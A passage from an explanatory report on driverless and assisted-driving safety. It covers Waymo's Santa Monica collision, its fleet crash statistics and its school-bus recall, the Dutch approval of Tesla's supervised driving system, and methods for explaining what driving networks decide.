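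A computer could plausibly have an advantage of that size over a person, and it matters because an impact at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph. But the result is very sensitive to timing. If the human in this illustration responded a tenth of a second sooner, the impact speed would fall from 14 to about 12 mph, and if the human responded a tenth of a second later, it would rise to about 16 mph. Waymo published 14 mph without a range.

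### The speed before the child appeared

NHTSA is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the hour and the young pedestrians nearby. It also plans to examine how Waymo intends its cars to behave around schools at drop-off and pick-up times, including whether they keep to posted speed limits. Much of this concerns the car's approach, before the girl was visible, when the system still had time to change the car's speed.

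The model driver cannot be used to answer that question, because it starts at the speed Waymo's car was already travelling. If the car approached too fast, the model driver did too. Scanlon and colleagues say that their model covers only collision avoidance, the emergency response, and not conflict avoidance, the earlier driving that keeps emergencies from arising. The skill most relevant in Santa Monica was managing occlusions, which means allowing for what a parked van or a queue of cars may hide, and they list it among the skills the model leaves out.

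Their results also show how much it matters how a car is driven before an emergency. Ordinary driving prevented 20 of the 36 avoidable crashes in Chandler, and emergency manoeuvres prevented 12 more. In one simulation, the model driver had a slightly higher risk of serious injury than the real motorist. The motorist had been driving just below the speed limit, but the model driver used the Waymo car's speed, which was exactly at the limit.

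The same calculation for Santa Monica, again as an illustration, assumes that the human takes one second to respond and the car 0.7 seconds, including any delay in the brakes. For the results to match Waymo's two impact speeds, the girl must have come into view 8.9 metres ahead. The table keeps that distance fixed and changes only the approach speed.

| Approach speed | Waymo's car | Attentive human |
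|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | hits her at 23 mph | hits her at 25 mph |
| 17 mph | hits her at 6 mph | hits her at 14 mph |
| 15 mph | stops 1 m short | hits her at 8 mph |
| 13 mph | stops 2.4 m short | stops 0.7 m short |

The car would have stopped in time if it had approached 2 mph slower. At 13 mph, even the slower-reacting human would have stopped, so driving 4 mph slower more than makes up for the slower reaction. The one-second response is a guess, but 0.75 seconds gives the same pattern. The calculation also treats the girl as standing still, but she came from the car's left and was almost past it when its right-hand side hit her. A car arriving a fraction of a second later might therefore have missed her without stopping.

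The top row is the best point in Waymo's favour. The speed limit where the collision happened was 25 mph, and a human driving at that speed would barely have started braking before hitting her. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, made a similar point in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. He said that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit, that many people in school zones do not, and that a faster car would have done more harm. The car may have been quicker to react and more cautious than a typical driver on that street, but Waymo has published no data on how fast people drive there at drop-off time.

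College Towns' *Waymo Hits a Kid Walking to School*, a commentator's account of a visit to the site, reaches a less favourable conclusion. The commentator argues that drivers should creep past the school at these hours, and that an ordinary person doing so might have done better than the car. He also says the car was speeding, because the limit in front of the school is 15 mph when children are present. But the NTSB puts the collision about 12 metres beyond the end of the 15 mph zone, and it has not said how fast the car was going inside that zone.

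The argument for driving slowly here applies whatever the speed limit. The car had just stopped outside the school, and much about the street suggested that a child might step out. Driving at 13 mph instead of 17 adds four seconds per hundred metres, and engineers can decide months in advance to use a lower speed at school drop-off times. UN rules for driverless vehicles use the standard of a competent and careful driver, and such a driver takes care when approaching a possible hazard as well as when reacting to it. On the published facts, a lower speed looks like the better choice, though that judgement is easier to make with hindsight. The argument has limits, because no taxi can crawl past every parked car in a city, and a child who appeared three metres ahead would be hit at any speed in the table.

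### What outsiders can check

The comparison with an attentive human estimates, after the fact, how another driver would have performed. If Waymo's inputs are right, it shows that the car responded to the emergency better than an attentive person would have. It does not explain the car's decisions, such as why it was doing 17 mph or whether its software had allowed for a child in the gap between the stopped cars.

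Waymo describes the model as "peer-reviewed" and links the term to its 2022 article about two scientific papers. Reviewers of those papers assessed the general method more than three years before the collision, so they could not have assessed the calculation for Santa Monica. To repeat that calculation, an outsider would need to know when the girl became visible, which two moments the analysts marked, the values of *a* and *b* they used, and when the brakes engaged. Waymo's statement gives none of these. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that applying the model to some scenarios takes expert judgement. A judgement that shifts the response by a tenth of a second changes the calculated speed by about 2 mph.

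Independent research on the model is also limited. A newer project, *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), aims to cover human braking and steering in a single model. Four of its seven authors worked for Waymo, which also gave Delft University of Technology money for part of the research. A benchmark that a company uses to judge its own cars would be more convincing if people with no connection to the company had fitted and tested it, though Waymo's involvement does not make the science wrong.

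NHTSA has asked Waymo for much of the missing explanation. It requested video of the 30 seconds before contact, synchronised with the car's planned path, its speed and its predictions of where other road users would go. It also requested a brief explanation of the decision-making that led to the collision, with further views of the software's perception and planning wherever the video does not make the car's behaviour clear. Other questions cover how the cars recognise school zones, children and groups of children, and what Waymo has changed since the collision. The spaces for the answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply. The NTSB's final report on the Tempe crash gave the public this kind of detail, and the board's Santa Monica investigation could eventually do so too.

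## Waymo's crash record and its school bus recall

The recordings from one car can show what happened in a collision, as they did in Tempe. To judge a whole fleet, researchers divide the number of crashes by the miles driven and compare that rate with the rate for human drivers in the same places. They don't need to know why any car braked or turned, just as a drug trial can show that patients live longer without showing how the drug works.

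Waymo publishes a comparison of this kind on its safety page. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo reports that they had 55 fewer crashes with serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 94.82 per cent. The expected number is therefore about 58 (55 ÷ 0.9482), and Waymo's cars had 3. The same arithmetic gives the other counts in the table, and some crashes fall into more than one category.

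| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's cars | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| an airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| an injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |

Chance matters more when the count is only three. A standard 95 per cent interval runs from 0.6 to 8.8, or a reduction of 85 to 99 per cent if the 58 is right. Waymo also lists a crash as "unknown" in this category when it cannot get the police report in time. Three late additions would double the count but still leave a 90 per cent reduction.

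### How Waymo builds the benchmark

Waymo's researchers calculate a crash rate for human drivers from police crash records and estimated miles driven in the counties where its cars operate. They include only passenger vehicles, leave out freeways, and count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that collides with someone else's car after 100 miles has the same crash rate as each of those drivers, but its rate would look twice as high as theirs if the researchers counted crashes for the human drivers.

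They then weight each part of a city by how much Waymo drives there. The benchmark for injury crashes varies greatly by location, with 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. They also raise the injury benchmark to allow for an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. They make no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes those two comparisons less favourable to Waymo.

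The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, unlike the Santa Monica comparison, which used a model driver. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive attentively. The benchmark also does not adjust for the time of day, although human crash rates are generally higher late at night.

In 2025, Waymo researchers published a peer-reviewed comparison using this method in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. It covered 56.7 million miles and divided crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a study of crash reports from all driverless operators. Waymo's newer figures show the same pattern, with 15 injury crashes of this type against an expected 404. The reduction in rear-end crashes was much smaller, with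 88 against an expected 169, and they now account for almost half of the injury crashes. In most of them, the other driver probably ran into the Waymo. Jang found that in the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars were struck about eight times as often as they struck another vehicle.

### Objections to the comparison

Waymo designed the benchmark, drove the miles and wrote the crash reports. The best check on its results is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. IIHS took the reports that companies must file with NHTSA, removed duplicates and trivial events, and kept the crashes that an ordinary person would probably have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo had 64 such crashes, 68 per cent fewer per mile than human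 drivers. It had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, close to the reduction Waymo itself reported. But IIHS still relied on Waymo's reports and mileage, and it could not calculate crash rates for other companies because they do not publish their mileage.

The two analyses appear to differ most in San Francisco, where IIHS found 35 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes and Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes. They measure different outcomes over different years, so both may be right. But San Francisco strongly affects Waymo's overall result because it accounts for more than half of the expected injury crashes and less than a third of the miles. If Waymo's benchmark there were double the correct figure, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 76 per cent.

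Another objection is that many robotaxis are empty when they crash, so there are fewer people to hurt. Jang found nobody inside in 52 per cent of driverless crashes. Among the crashes Jang compared for severity, 28 per cent of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66 per cent of those involving human drivers. Counting only occupied driverless cars raised the driverless figure to 44 per cent, so empty cars explain about 42 per cent of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes have fallen as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer for the overall record, but it doesn't show how much safer passengers are.

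Missing reports are a smaller worry, because companies must report every crash with an alleged injury or a deployed airbag, while IIHS estimates that people leave about a third of injury crashes unreported. The written descriptions in the companies' reports are less complete. Jang found that at least 46 per cent of the reports that named a police agency in a separate field never mentioned the police in the description. These omissions have little effect on Waymo's counts, which mostly use the separate fields, but they make the descriptions less useful for learning why a crash happened.

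The comparison covers only surface streets, so the 95 per cent figure should not be applied to freeways. Waymo restricted freeway driving in 2026 after problems around construction zones, and began to resume it on 25 June with new software, according to a recall report it filed with NHTSA. In November, California barred its robotaxis from state freeways. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the state said that three had driven into closed construction zones and another had tried to pass a police car that was slowing traffic. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo then recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane fault.

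### How many miles it takes to judge deaths

More severe events tend to be rarer, so a company needs more miles to measure their rate. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) made this point when Waymo had 6.1 million miles to analyse, all with trained operators on board. It takes fewer miles to detect a large difference from human drivers than a small one.

For deaths, the calculation is short. Suppose a fleet causes or is involved in r deaths per mile on average, and the deaths occur independently. The probability of seeing none in n miles is

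P(no deaths) = e^(−rn)

If r were high, a long run without a death would be surprising. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of r at which such a run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n

Potter reports in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* that the US death rate was 1.02 per 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. To show a lower rate, a fleet with no deaths would need to drive about 294 million miles (3 ÷ 1.02 × 100 million). At the full-year 2025 rate of 1.10, it would need about 273 million. Waymo's 271 million miles fall just short of both. At the 2026 rate, one would expect only 2.8 deaths over that distance, so even a record of no deaths would barely be distinguishable from chance.

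Waymo's record is not perfect in this sense. In January 2025, a Tesla travelling at about 95 mph hit several stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo at a red light, and one person died, according to Humanoid Liability's *waymo 2025 incident tracker*. The Waymo did not cause the crash, but the crash counts because the human benchmark also includes stationary cars hit by others. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately. Its three crashes with serious injury or death include any fatal ones whose police reports it has obtained, so the table goes up to three deaths, assuming one per crash.

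| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.02 | Upper bound after 271 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 294 million | 1.10 per 100 million miles |
| 1 | 465 million | 1.75 |
| 2 | 617 million | 2.32 |
| 3 | 760 million | 2.86 |

The national rate is also only a rough comparison for a city taxi service, since it includes freeways and country roads. Waymo has published fatal-crash benchmarks but agrees that it has not yet driven far enough to use them. The large drop in serious injuries makes it likely that deaths are lower too, because the same kinds of crash cause both, but the death count alone cannot confirm this.

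### Many versions, one total

These calculations treat 271 million miles as the record of a single driver, but Waymo keeps changing the software. An example on its safety page gives 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. The current total is 80 in 271.3 million, so the roughly 200 million miles since then had 46, or 0.23 per million. The pooled rate of 0.29 therefore describes neither period. The human benchmark hardly changed. Better software may explain the improvement, although new routes or traffic conditions could have contributed.

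Judging each version separately would be fairer but would leave far too little data. Humanoid Liability puts Waymo's total a year earlier at 96 million miles, so the fleet drove about 175 million miles in the year to June 2026. A version in use for two months would cover roughly 29 million miles. Even if nobody died in those miles, the upper bound on that version's death rate would be about ten times the national rate.

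Waymo replies that safety researchers routinely pool data from different versions, and even different manufacturers, when they study features such as automatic braking. It adds that most of its miles are recent and that it tests each version before release. These points reasonably justify pooling the miles to measure the benefit so far. But as evidence about the next version, the record mainly shows that Waymo's testing has usually worked. An update can still introduce a fault that none of the earlier miles could have revealed.

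### The cars that passed school buses

One update did that in the autumn of 2025. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals and to stay stopped. Waymo's cars began stopping or slowing for these buses and then driving past them. Waymo gave the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA. The software already had a feature for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A version dated 20 August changed how it predicted other road users' behavior. As a result, the software sometimes calculated that a waiting Waymo was blocking the bus and moved the car on to clear the way.

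The first event that Waymo knows of happened on 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after media reports about an incident in Atlanta. According to NHTSA's later request for information, a Waymo came out of a side street, crossed in front of a stopped bus near children who were getting off, and drove down the other side. Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while analysing a rise in such events, and the company updated every car between 5 and 17 November. With the repair already made, Waymo decided on 2 December to recall 3,067 vehicles and filed the recall on 10 December. The company counted 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

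Waymo believed that the repaired software performed better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The Austin school district disagreed. It had documented 19 violations, including one in which a car moved off while a student was crossing. It reported five in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. The district asked Waymo to stop operating during school pick-up and drop-off times. Waymo refused, and another incident followed on 1 December, according to a Reuters article in the AI Incident Database.

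On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, to investigate whether the repair was adequate. It has not concluded that the repair failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post quoting the agency's filing, reports that "a majority" of the known incidents happened after 17 November 2025. The filing keeps the total confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how many incidents that is. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car can pass a bus without being cited, as happened on 22 September.

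### Why the average missed it

None of these incidents caused a crash, so they did not affect Waymo's crash statistics. Even a crash might have made little difference. If a car had seriously injured one child, the count in the first table would have risen from 3 to 4, and the reduction would have fallen from 95 to 93 per cent.

A fleet's overall crash rate is an average over all the situations its cars meet:

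overall rate = sum of (share of miles in each situation × crash rate in that situation)

Suppose a situation makes up 0.1 per cent of the miles, and people crash there at their usual rate. A fleet could crash ten times as often as people do in that situation and 82 per cent less often everywhere else, and still crash 81 per cent less often overall. Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, but their lapses vary from person to person. A software fault is in every car that runs the same version, so similar conditions can trigger it repeatedly.

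Waymo found the fault through statistics, but only by tracking one kind of event instead of the total. The engineers also needed an explanation to repair it. The feature for yielding to buses and the new prediction method caused the behaviour only in combination, which a count of violations would not have revealed. An engineer can test such an explanation by replaying the recorded encounters with the yielding feature turned off. If the car then remains stopped, the explanation is probably right, and engineers should also check the feature around fire engines and ambulances.

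A correct explanation may cover only some of the incidents. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026, two months after the repair. An empty Waymo stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

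The car was stationary, so a human agent had time to review the decision, unlike in Tempe or Santa Monica, but the agent gave the wrong answer. The NTSB has not yet explained why, or said what the agent could see. Changing the yielding feature would not have corrected that answer. The repair might involve giving agents a clearer picture or better training, or making the car stay stopped while it detects a stop arm. NHTSA's count does not separate later incidents like this one from those caused by the original fault, so the agency has also asked about causes.

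The 3/n rule gives a rough estimate of how much evidence a repair needs, with n counting stopped buses instead of miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars fail at fewer than one stopped bus in a hundred, Waymo would need about 300 encounters in a row without a violation. For one in a thousand, it would need about 3,000. Its recall report does not give the number of stopped buses its cars have met. Simulation can supply more encounters if it includes the remote agent as well as the car.

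## Tesla's camera-based driving system and its approval in the Netherlands

On 10 April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved a Tesla system that steers, brakes and accelerates by itself in cities and on motorways. It is a driver assistance system, so unlike Waymo's taxis, the car still needs a driver to supervise it. Tesla sold it as Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and now calls it Tesla Assisted Driving. The Netherlands was the first European country to allow it outside test drives, according to heise online's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands* (2026). The system's safety depends on how well the software drives and the driver corrects it, so RDW had to judge the two together.

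### From camera images to steering

Eight cameras cover every direction around the car, according to *Article 39*, Tesla's public evidence for European regulators. The Uber test car in Tempe also had radar and a laser scanner, which measure distance directly. A camera records the direction of each point in view but not its distance, so a 0.9-metre child 10 metres away looks as tall in the image as a 1.8-metre adult 20 metres away.

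Driving from cameras therefore takes four steps, which the car repeats many times a second:

1. Each camera delivers an image, which is a grid of numbers for brightness and colour.
2. A neural network combines the latest images with earlier ones into an internal picture of the scene, including where the road runs, what is near the car and how it is moving.
3. From that picture, the network plans a path, a series of positions and speeds for the next few seconds.
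4. The car turns the start of the path into commands for the steering, accelerator and brakes.

In the second step, the network can estimate distance from the usual size of an object, the point where it meets the road, and the way it shifts in the image as the car moves. The time to collision is easier to get, because it does not require the distance:

time to collision = apparent size ÷ rate of growth of the apparent size

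If the image of a van ahead widens from 100 to 102 pixels in a tenth of a second, it is growing by 20 pixels a second, and the car will reach the van in about five seconds at the current closing speed. Markkula and colleagues found that human drivers respond to this growth, called looming. Glare, fog or a dirty lens can spoil all of these clues at once.

In a modular car, each step produces a result that engineers can check, such as "cyclist, 12 metres ahead, moving left." The steps of an end-to-end network exchange long lists of numbers, and training determines what they stand for. In April 2026, a Dutch user posted a video of the Tesla system changing lanes across a solid white line. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) reproduced the post in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026). The network may have missed the line, or it may have detected the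 line and crossed anyway because human drivers in its training data did so. A modular car's logs could show which cause was responsible, as they did in Tempe. Engineers can give an end-to-end network extra outputs that list objects and lane lines, but these show only that the network contains the information, not that the planned path depended on it.

Tesla discloses little about the network in this evidence, which consists mostly of statistics. The company says that the network learned to imitate good human driving, and that trained operators drove manually in Europe to provide examples. It says that behaviors such as keeping a safe distance and obeying traffic signals emerged from this training. If so, an inspector would find no written rule for stopping at a red light. For more detail, Tesla refers readers to a conference talk by Ashok Elluswamy, its director of AI.

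### An exemption from the driver assistance rules

UN Regulation 171 sets the European rules for such systems. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that they may help control the car's motion for a sustained period, but the driver must monitor the surroundings and intervene when necessary. Tesla's system does several things the regulation forbids. Tesla argues that a learned network cannot fit rules written for predictable, rule-based software.

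RDW therefore used Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval regulation, an exemption for new technologies that are incompatible with the common rules. The manufacturer must show an equivalent level of safety. The approval is provisional and applies only in the country that grants it, although other countries may recognise it while the EU decides.

Tesla asked for five exemptions. Two would let the system start manoeuvres such as lane changes by itself, on motorways and on other roads, without asking the driver to hold the wheel. A third would let it start manoeuvres even when it had detected that the driver was inattentive or was already warning them. The other two concerned harder cornering and driving above the speed limit to match surrounding traffic. BMW and Ford already had approvals for hands-off driving in Europe, but only on motorways.

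Speeding became one of the main obstacles to wider approval. Drivers could at first set the system to exceed the limit by up to 50 per cent, or 75 km/h on a 50 km/h street, which makes the braking distance 2.25 times as long as at the limit. Tesla has since cut the margin to 10 per cent, which reduces that figure to 1.21. The margin also returns to zero whenever the car starts, and drivers must hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h, as Jakobi (2026) reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving*.

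### How RDW tested it

RDW examined the system for more than 18 months. In *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, RDW says it carried out more than 1,000 test runs with its own equipment and spent over 3,000 hours testing on tracks and public roads, including in busy city traffic and extreme weather. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres that cars had driven in Europe with the system on.

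For comparison, RDW used data from the latest Teslas without the system. This was sensible because those cars already have the crash-avoidance features that EU law requires. A comparison with older cars would have made the benefits of ordinary emergency braking look like benefits of the new system. RDW also checked how Tesla had collected its data, and RDW's own experts reviewed the statistical analysis. Since the approval, Tesla has had to report on the system every month instead of once a year.

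The public has seen RDW's conclusion but few of its results. RDW has not said how many test runs the system failed, what counted as a failure, or how large the difference was between the two groups of cars. It says it is limited in what it can release because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information during type approval. In April, RDW called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems", but after a parliamentary debate in June it said only "at least as safe", and outsiders cannot tell which claim the results support.

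Test runs suit dangers that engineers can stage repeatedly, such as a dummy stepping into the road. But a thousand runs spread over many situations provide little evidence about each one. If RDW had divided them equally among 50 situations, each would have had 20 runs, and 20 successes in a row rule out only failure rates above about 14 per cent. A learned network may also behave differently in a case that looks similar to a tested one.

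### What 1.8 million kilometres can show

Serious crashes are too rare for this distance to reveal much about them. Tesla's figures for 2025 imply that European customers driving by hand, in cars with modern safety features, had about 0.28 crashes per million miles in which an airbag or similar restraint deployed. At that rate, one would expect only 0.3 such crashes in 1.8 million kilometres. A system five times as dangerous would still have had a fair chance of causing none:

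P(no crashes) = e^(−0.3 × 5) ≈ 0.22

RDW's comparison must therefore have relied mainly on more frequent events, such as emergency braking. On most European roads, Tesla's trained operators triggered automatic emergency braking at least 70 per cent less often with the system on than customers did when driving by hand. On small local streets, the rate was slightly higher with the system on, at 683 per million miles against 654. That difference is based on only 37 events and could easily be chance, but Tesla has not shown an improvement on the streets where children are most likely to step out. Also, if emergency braking uses the same cameras as the driving network, the count will omit any pedestrian whom both fail to detect.

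Tesla has far more crash data from North America. The table shows how many crashes per million miles deployed an airbag or similar restraint. The manually driven cars in it all have modern safety features.

| Type of road | North America, system on | North America, manual | Europe, manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.118 | 0.213 | 0.117 |
| Main road | 0.144 | 0.459 | 0.252 |
| Busier urban street | 0.383 | 0.760 | 0.454 |
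| Local street | 0.597 | 0.999 | 0.619 |

Teslas crashed 40 to 69 per cent less often with the system on than when driven manually on the same types of North American road. The system's North American crash rate showed no clear advantage over manual driving in Europe, on either highways or local streets. This comparison may understate the system's safety, since European roads are safer for everyone and the system might also crash less there.

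Tesla acknowledges that it could not adjust these figures for weather, traffic, time of day or route difficulty. Drivers decide when to switch the system on, and if they prefer easy conditions, it will look safer than it is. Tesla counts a crash against the system if it was on at any point in the previous five seconds, so a last-moment takeover does not remove the crash from the record. But the figures omit mistakes that the driver corrects in time to prevent a crash. They measure the safety of the driver and the software together, which is appropriate for a driver assistance system, but not how often the software makes a dangerous mistake.

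RDW warns that the American and European versions of the software are not comparable. Supporters can use this to discount American investigations of the system, but it also makes the American crash figures weaker evidence about the European version.

Evidence from Dutch owners should be more useful. RDW reported that by June, nearly 40,000 cars with the system had driven about 24 million kilometres without "any relevant incidents". At the European rate for manual driving, about four crashes with a deployed airbag would be expected over that distance, or fewer than two if it was all on highways. Having no such crashes would be encouraging, but RDW does not define a relevant incident or make clear whether the system was on for the whole distance. Publishing the number of crashes with the system on and off, by type of road, would answer much of the criticism without revealing how the network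 works.

### Which errors a driver can correct

The driver's ability to intervene depends on the kind of mistake. The times in the table are illustrative, for a car travelling at 50 km/h. Where the driver has to brake, the times are based on the same brake delay and braking force as the earlier pedestrian example.

| What the car does | Time for the driver to respond | Can the driver correct it? |
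|---|---|---|
| drives too fast for the street | many seconds | yes, if they notice |
| drifts slowly towards the lane line | 3.5 s | usually |
| fails to slow for a red light | 1.5 s | only if they are ready |
| swerves sharply out of its lane | 0.7 s | almost never |
| fails to brake for a pedestrian who steps out 20 metres ahead | 0.15 s | no |

For the lane errors, the car starts 0.7 metres from the line. It drifts sideways at 0.2 metres per second in the slow case and accelerates sideways at 3 metres per second squared in the fast one. A driver whose hands are off the wheel must also reach for it.

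At a red light, a driver has little time to step in if the car fails to brake. A car that brakes gently, at 2.5 metres per second squared, starts about 39 metres before the stop line, while one that brakes hard can wait until about 14 metres. A driver who expects the car to slow down has no sign of trouble until it passes the 39-metre point. The car covers the next 25 metres in 1.8 seconds. Subtracting the brakes' delay leaves 1.5 seconds, roughly the reaction time of a surprised driver. Drivers can avoid the problem by braking early at every red light, but then they get little help from the system.

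The takeover studies described earlier mostly measured how drivers responded to a warning. A network that has misread the scene usually cannot warn the driver, because it has not detected its mistake.

### Monitoring the driver's attention

A camera in the cabin tracks the driver's eyes, and the system checks whether the driver's hands are free to take the wheel. If the driver is inattentive, the system gives increasingly urgent warnings, then tells the driver to take over immediately, and finally slows the car to a stop if the driver does not respond. Repeated inattention temporarily locks the driver out of the system. Monitoring like this could have interrupted the five-second downward glance that preceded the Tempe crash.

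Gaze is only a rough measure of attention, since a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else. To test whether supervising the system makes drivers less alert, Tesla analysed 28,307 lane changes by its engineering drivers in Europe. With the system on, drivers looked at a mirror, side window or screen in the five seconds before crossing the line about 92 per cent of the time. When driving by hand, they did so 91 per cent of the time before moving left and 81 per cent before moving right. This is evidence against an immediate loss of attention, but the drivers were trained staff whose job was to watch the car. Tesla says demonstration drives by untrained people gave consistent results, but these drives do not show what happens after months of ordinary use.

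Tesla's fixed-route tests in six European cities included 6,974 roundabouts. The system passed 98.9 per cent of them, failing about one in 91, and Tesla classed none of the failures as safety-critical. At that rate, a commuter who drives through four roundabouts a day would go more than three weeks between failures on average, long enough for the automation complacency seen in Tempe to set in.

The third exemption adds to the risk by allowing the car to begin a manoeuvre while the driver is inattentive. In North America, Tesla recorded 513 million lane changes with the system on in two months of 2025, and 2.5 per cent of them came within seven seconds after a warning to the driver. Tesla concludes that drivers are highly attentive, but this small proportion still amounts to about 13 million lane changes. Waiting until the driver looked up would usually delay the manoeuvre by only a few seconds,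 so the benefit of this exemption seems small compared with the risk.

### The dispute over EU approval

ETSC has argued in detail against approval in statements and letters since April. In a June letter to ministers, ETSC (2026) argued that no public evidence showed that the system improves safety without creating new risks. It also cited the NTSB's investigation of two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy concluded that such systems "function primarily as convenience features rather than safety enhancements." ETSC accepts that monitoring reduces drivers' overreliance but says that nothing yet shows it eliminates overreliance.

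ETSC also objects to the procedure. If the EU authorises the system, Article 40 of the same regulation requires the European Commission to start adapting the general rules, as ETSC explains in *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*. A committee that meets in private would therefore shape the rules for every manufacturer by voting to exempt one company. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), published on 1 December ahead of that vote, shows a picture of the system exceeding a speed limit.

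Supporters include the German transport minister, Steffen Bilger, who wants drivers across the EU to have the system as soon as possible. His ministry accepts the 10 per cent speed margin because driving slightly above the limit can help traffic flow, according to Nedelea in *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany*. Just Auto reports that an Estonian official said the country approved the system, despite worries about speeding, because drivers remain responsible. Holding drivers responsible settles who is liable, but it does not help a driver who has 0.7 seconds to respond, and it risks creating the moral crumple zone that Elish described.

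Supporters' best argument is that there is a large body of crash data on the system from North America, and that waiting could lead to avoidable deaths if the apparent benefit is real. But Stan (2026) reports in *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software* that experts who examined Tesla's method for Reuters said the company's study provides no evidence that the system saves lives. Provisional approval in one country, with monthly reports, was a reasonable way to gather better evidence, but it would have been more useful if RDW had published that evidence before other countries followed.

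Twelve EU countries have recognised the Dutch approval, most recently Italy, according to Jakobi. The committee may vote on EU-wide authorisation on 15 December 2026, after two earlier meetings ended without a vote. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. France had been one of the most vocal critics, but on 4 December its transport minister said France would vote in favour, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). If the proposal fails, the national approvals will lapse after six months. Jakobi also reports that, according to a Commission letter, everyone involved still considered further technical changes necessary.

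### Self-certification and the Cybercab

American manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA checks afterwards. Tesla's American customers have therefore used versions of the system since 2020 without an advance examination like RDW's. According to ETSC, NHTSA had two open investigations into the American software in June 2026, one into cars that ran red lights and the other into the system's failure to warn drivers when its cameras' view is impaired.

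The Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat taxi, tests this approach further because it has no steering wheel, mirrors or brake pedal. Tesla began offering rides in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. A day later, NHTSA was opening an investigation into whether the vehicle complied with federal rules, according to NOTUS's *Feds Open Probe Into Elon Musk's Autonomous Taxis* (2026). In Europe, an authority would have had to settle that question before the first ride. But the investigation concerns missing equipment, so its findings would not show how well the car drives.

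One advantage of checking afterwards is that outsiders can read the documents NHTSA publishes from its investigations, as it did for Waymo's school bus recall. ETSC argues that Europe has no independent body to investigate these systems across the continent. RDW can investigate Tesla and impose measures on it, but it would be reviewing a system it approved.

Tesla's crash figures for supervised driving cannot establish that the Cybercab is safe, even if both use similar software. Those figures leave out crashes that drivers prevented by braking or taking the wheel. A Cybercab passenger can do neither, even when the car makes a mistake slowly enough that an attentive driver would easily correct it.

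## Driving models that state their reasons, and tests of those reasons

The Dutch video of a Tesla crossing a solid white line shows what the car did but not why. Researchers have three main ways to investigate a network they cannot interpret directly. They can compute a heat map of the camera image, train the network to write its reasons in words, or change the scene in a simulator and see how the car's behavior changes.

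### Heat maps over the camera image

A heat map, or saliency map, colours the parts of an image that most influenced a network's output. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, list several ways to make one. One way is to work backwards through the network and calculate how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter:

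influence of a pixel = change in steering ÷ small change in that pixel

Another method is to cover the image one patch at a time and record how much the steering changes. If covering the white line barely moved the Tesla's planned path, but covering the gap in the next lane moved it by a metre, the resulting map would colour the gap and leave the line dark.

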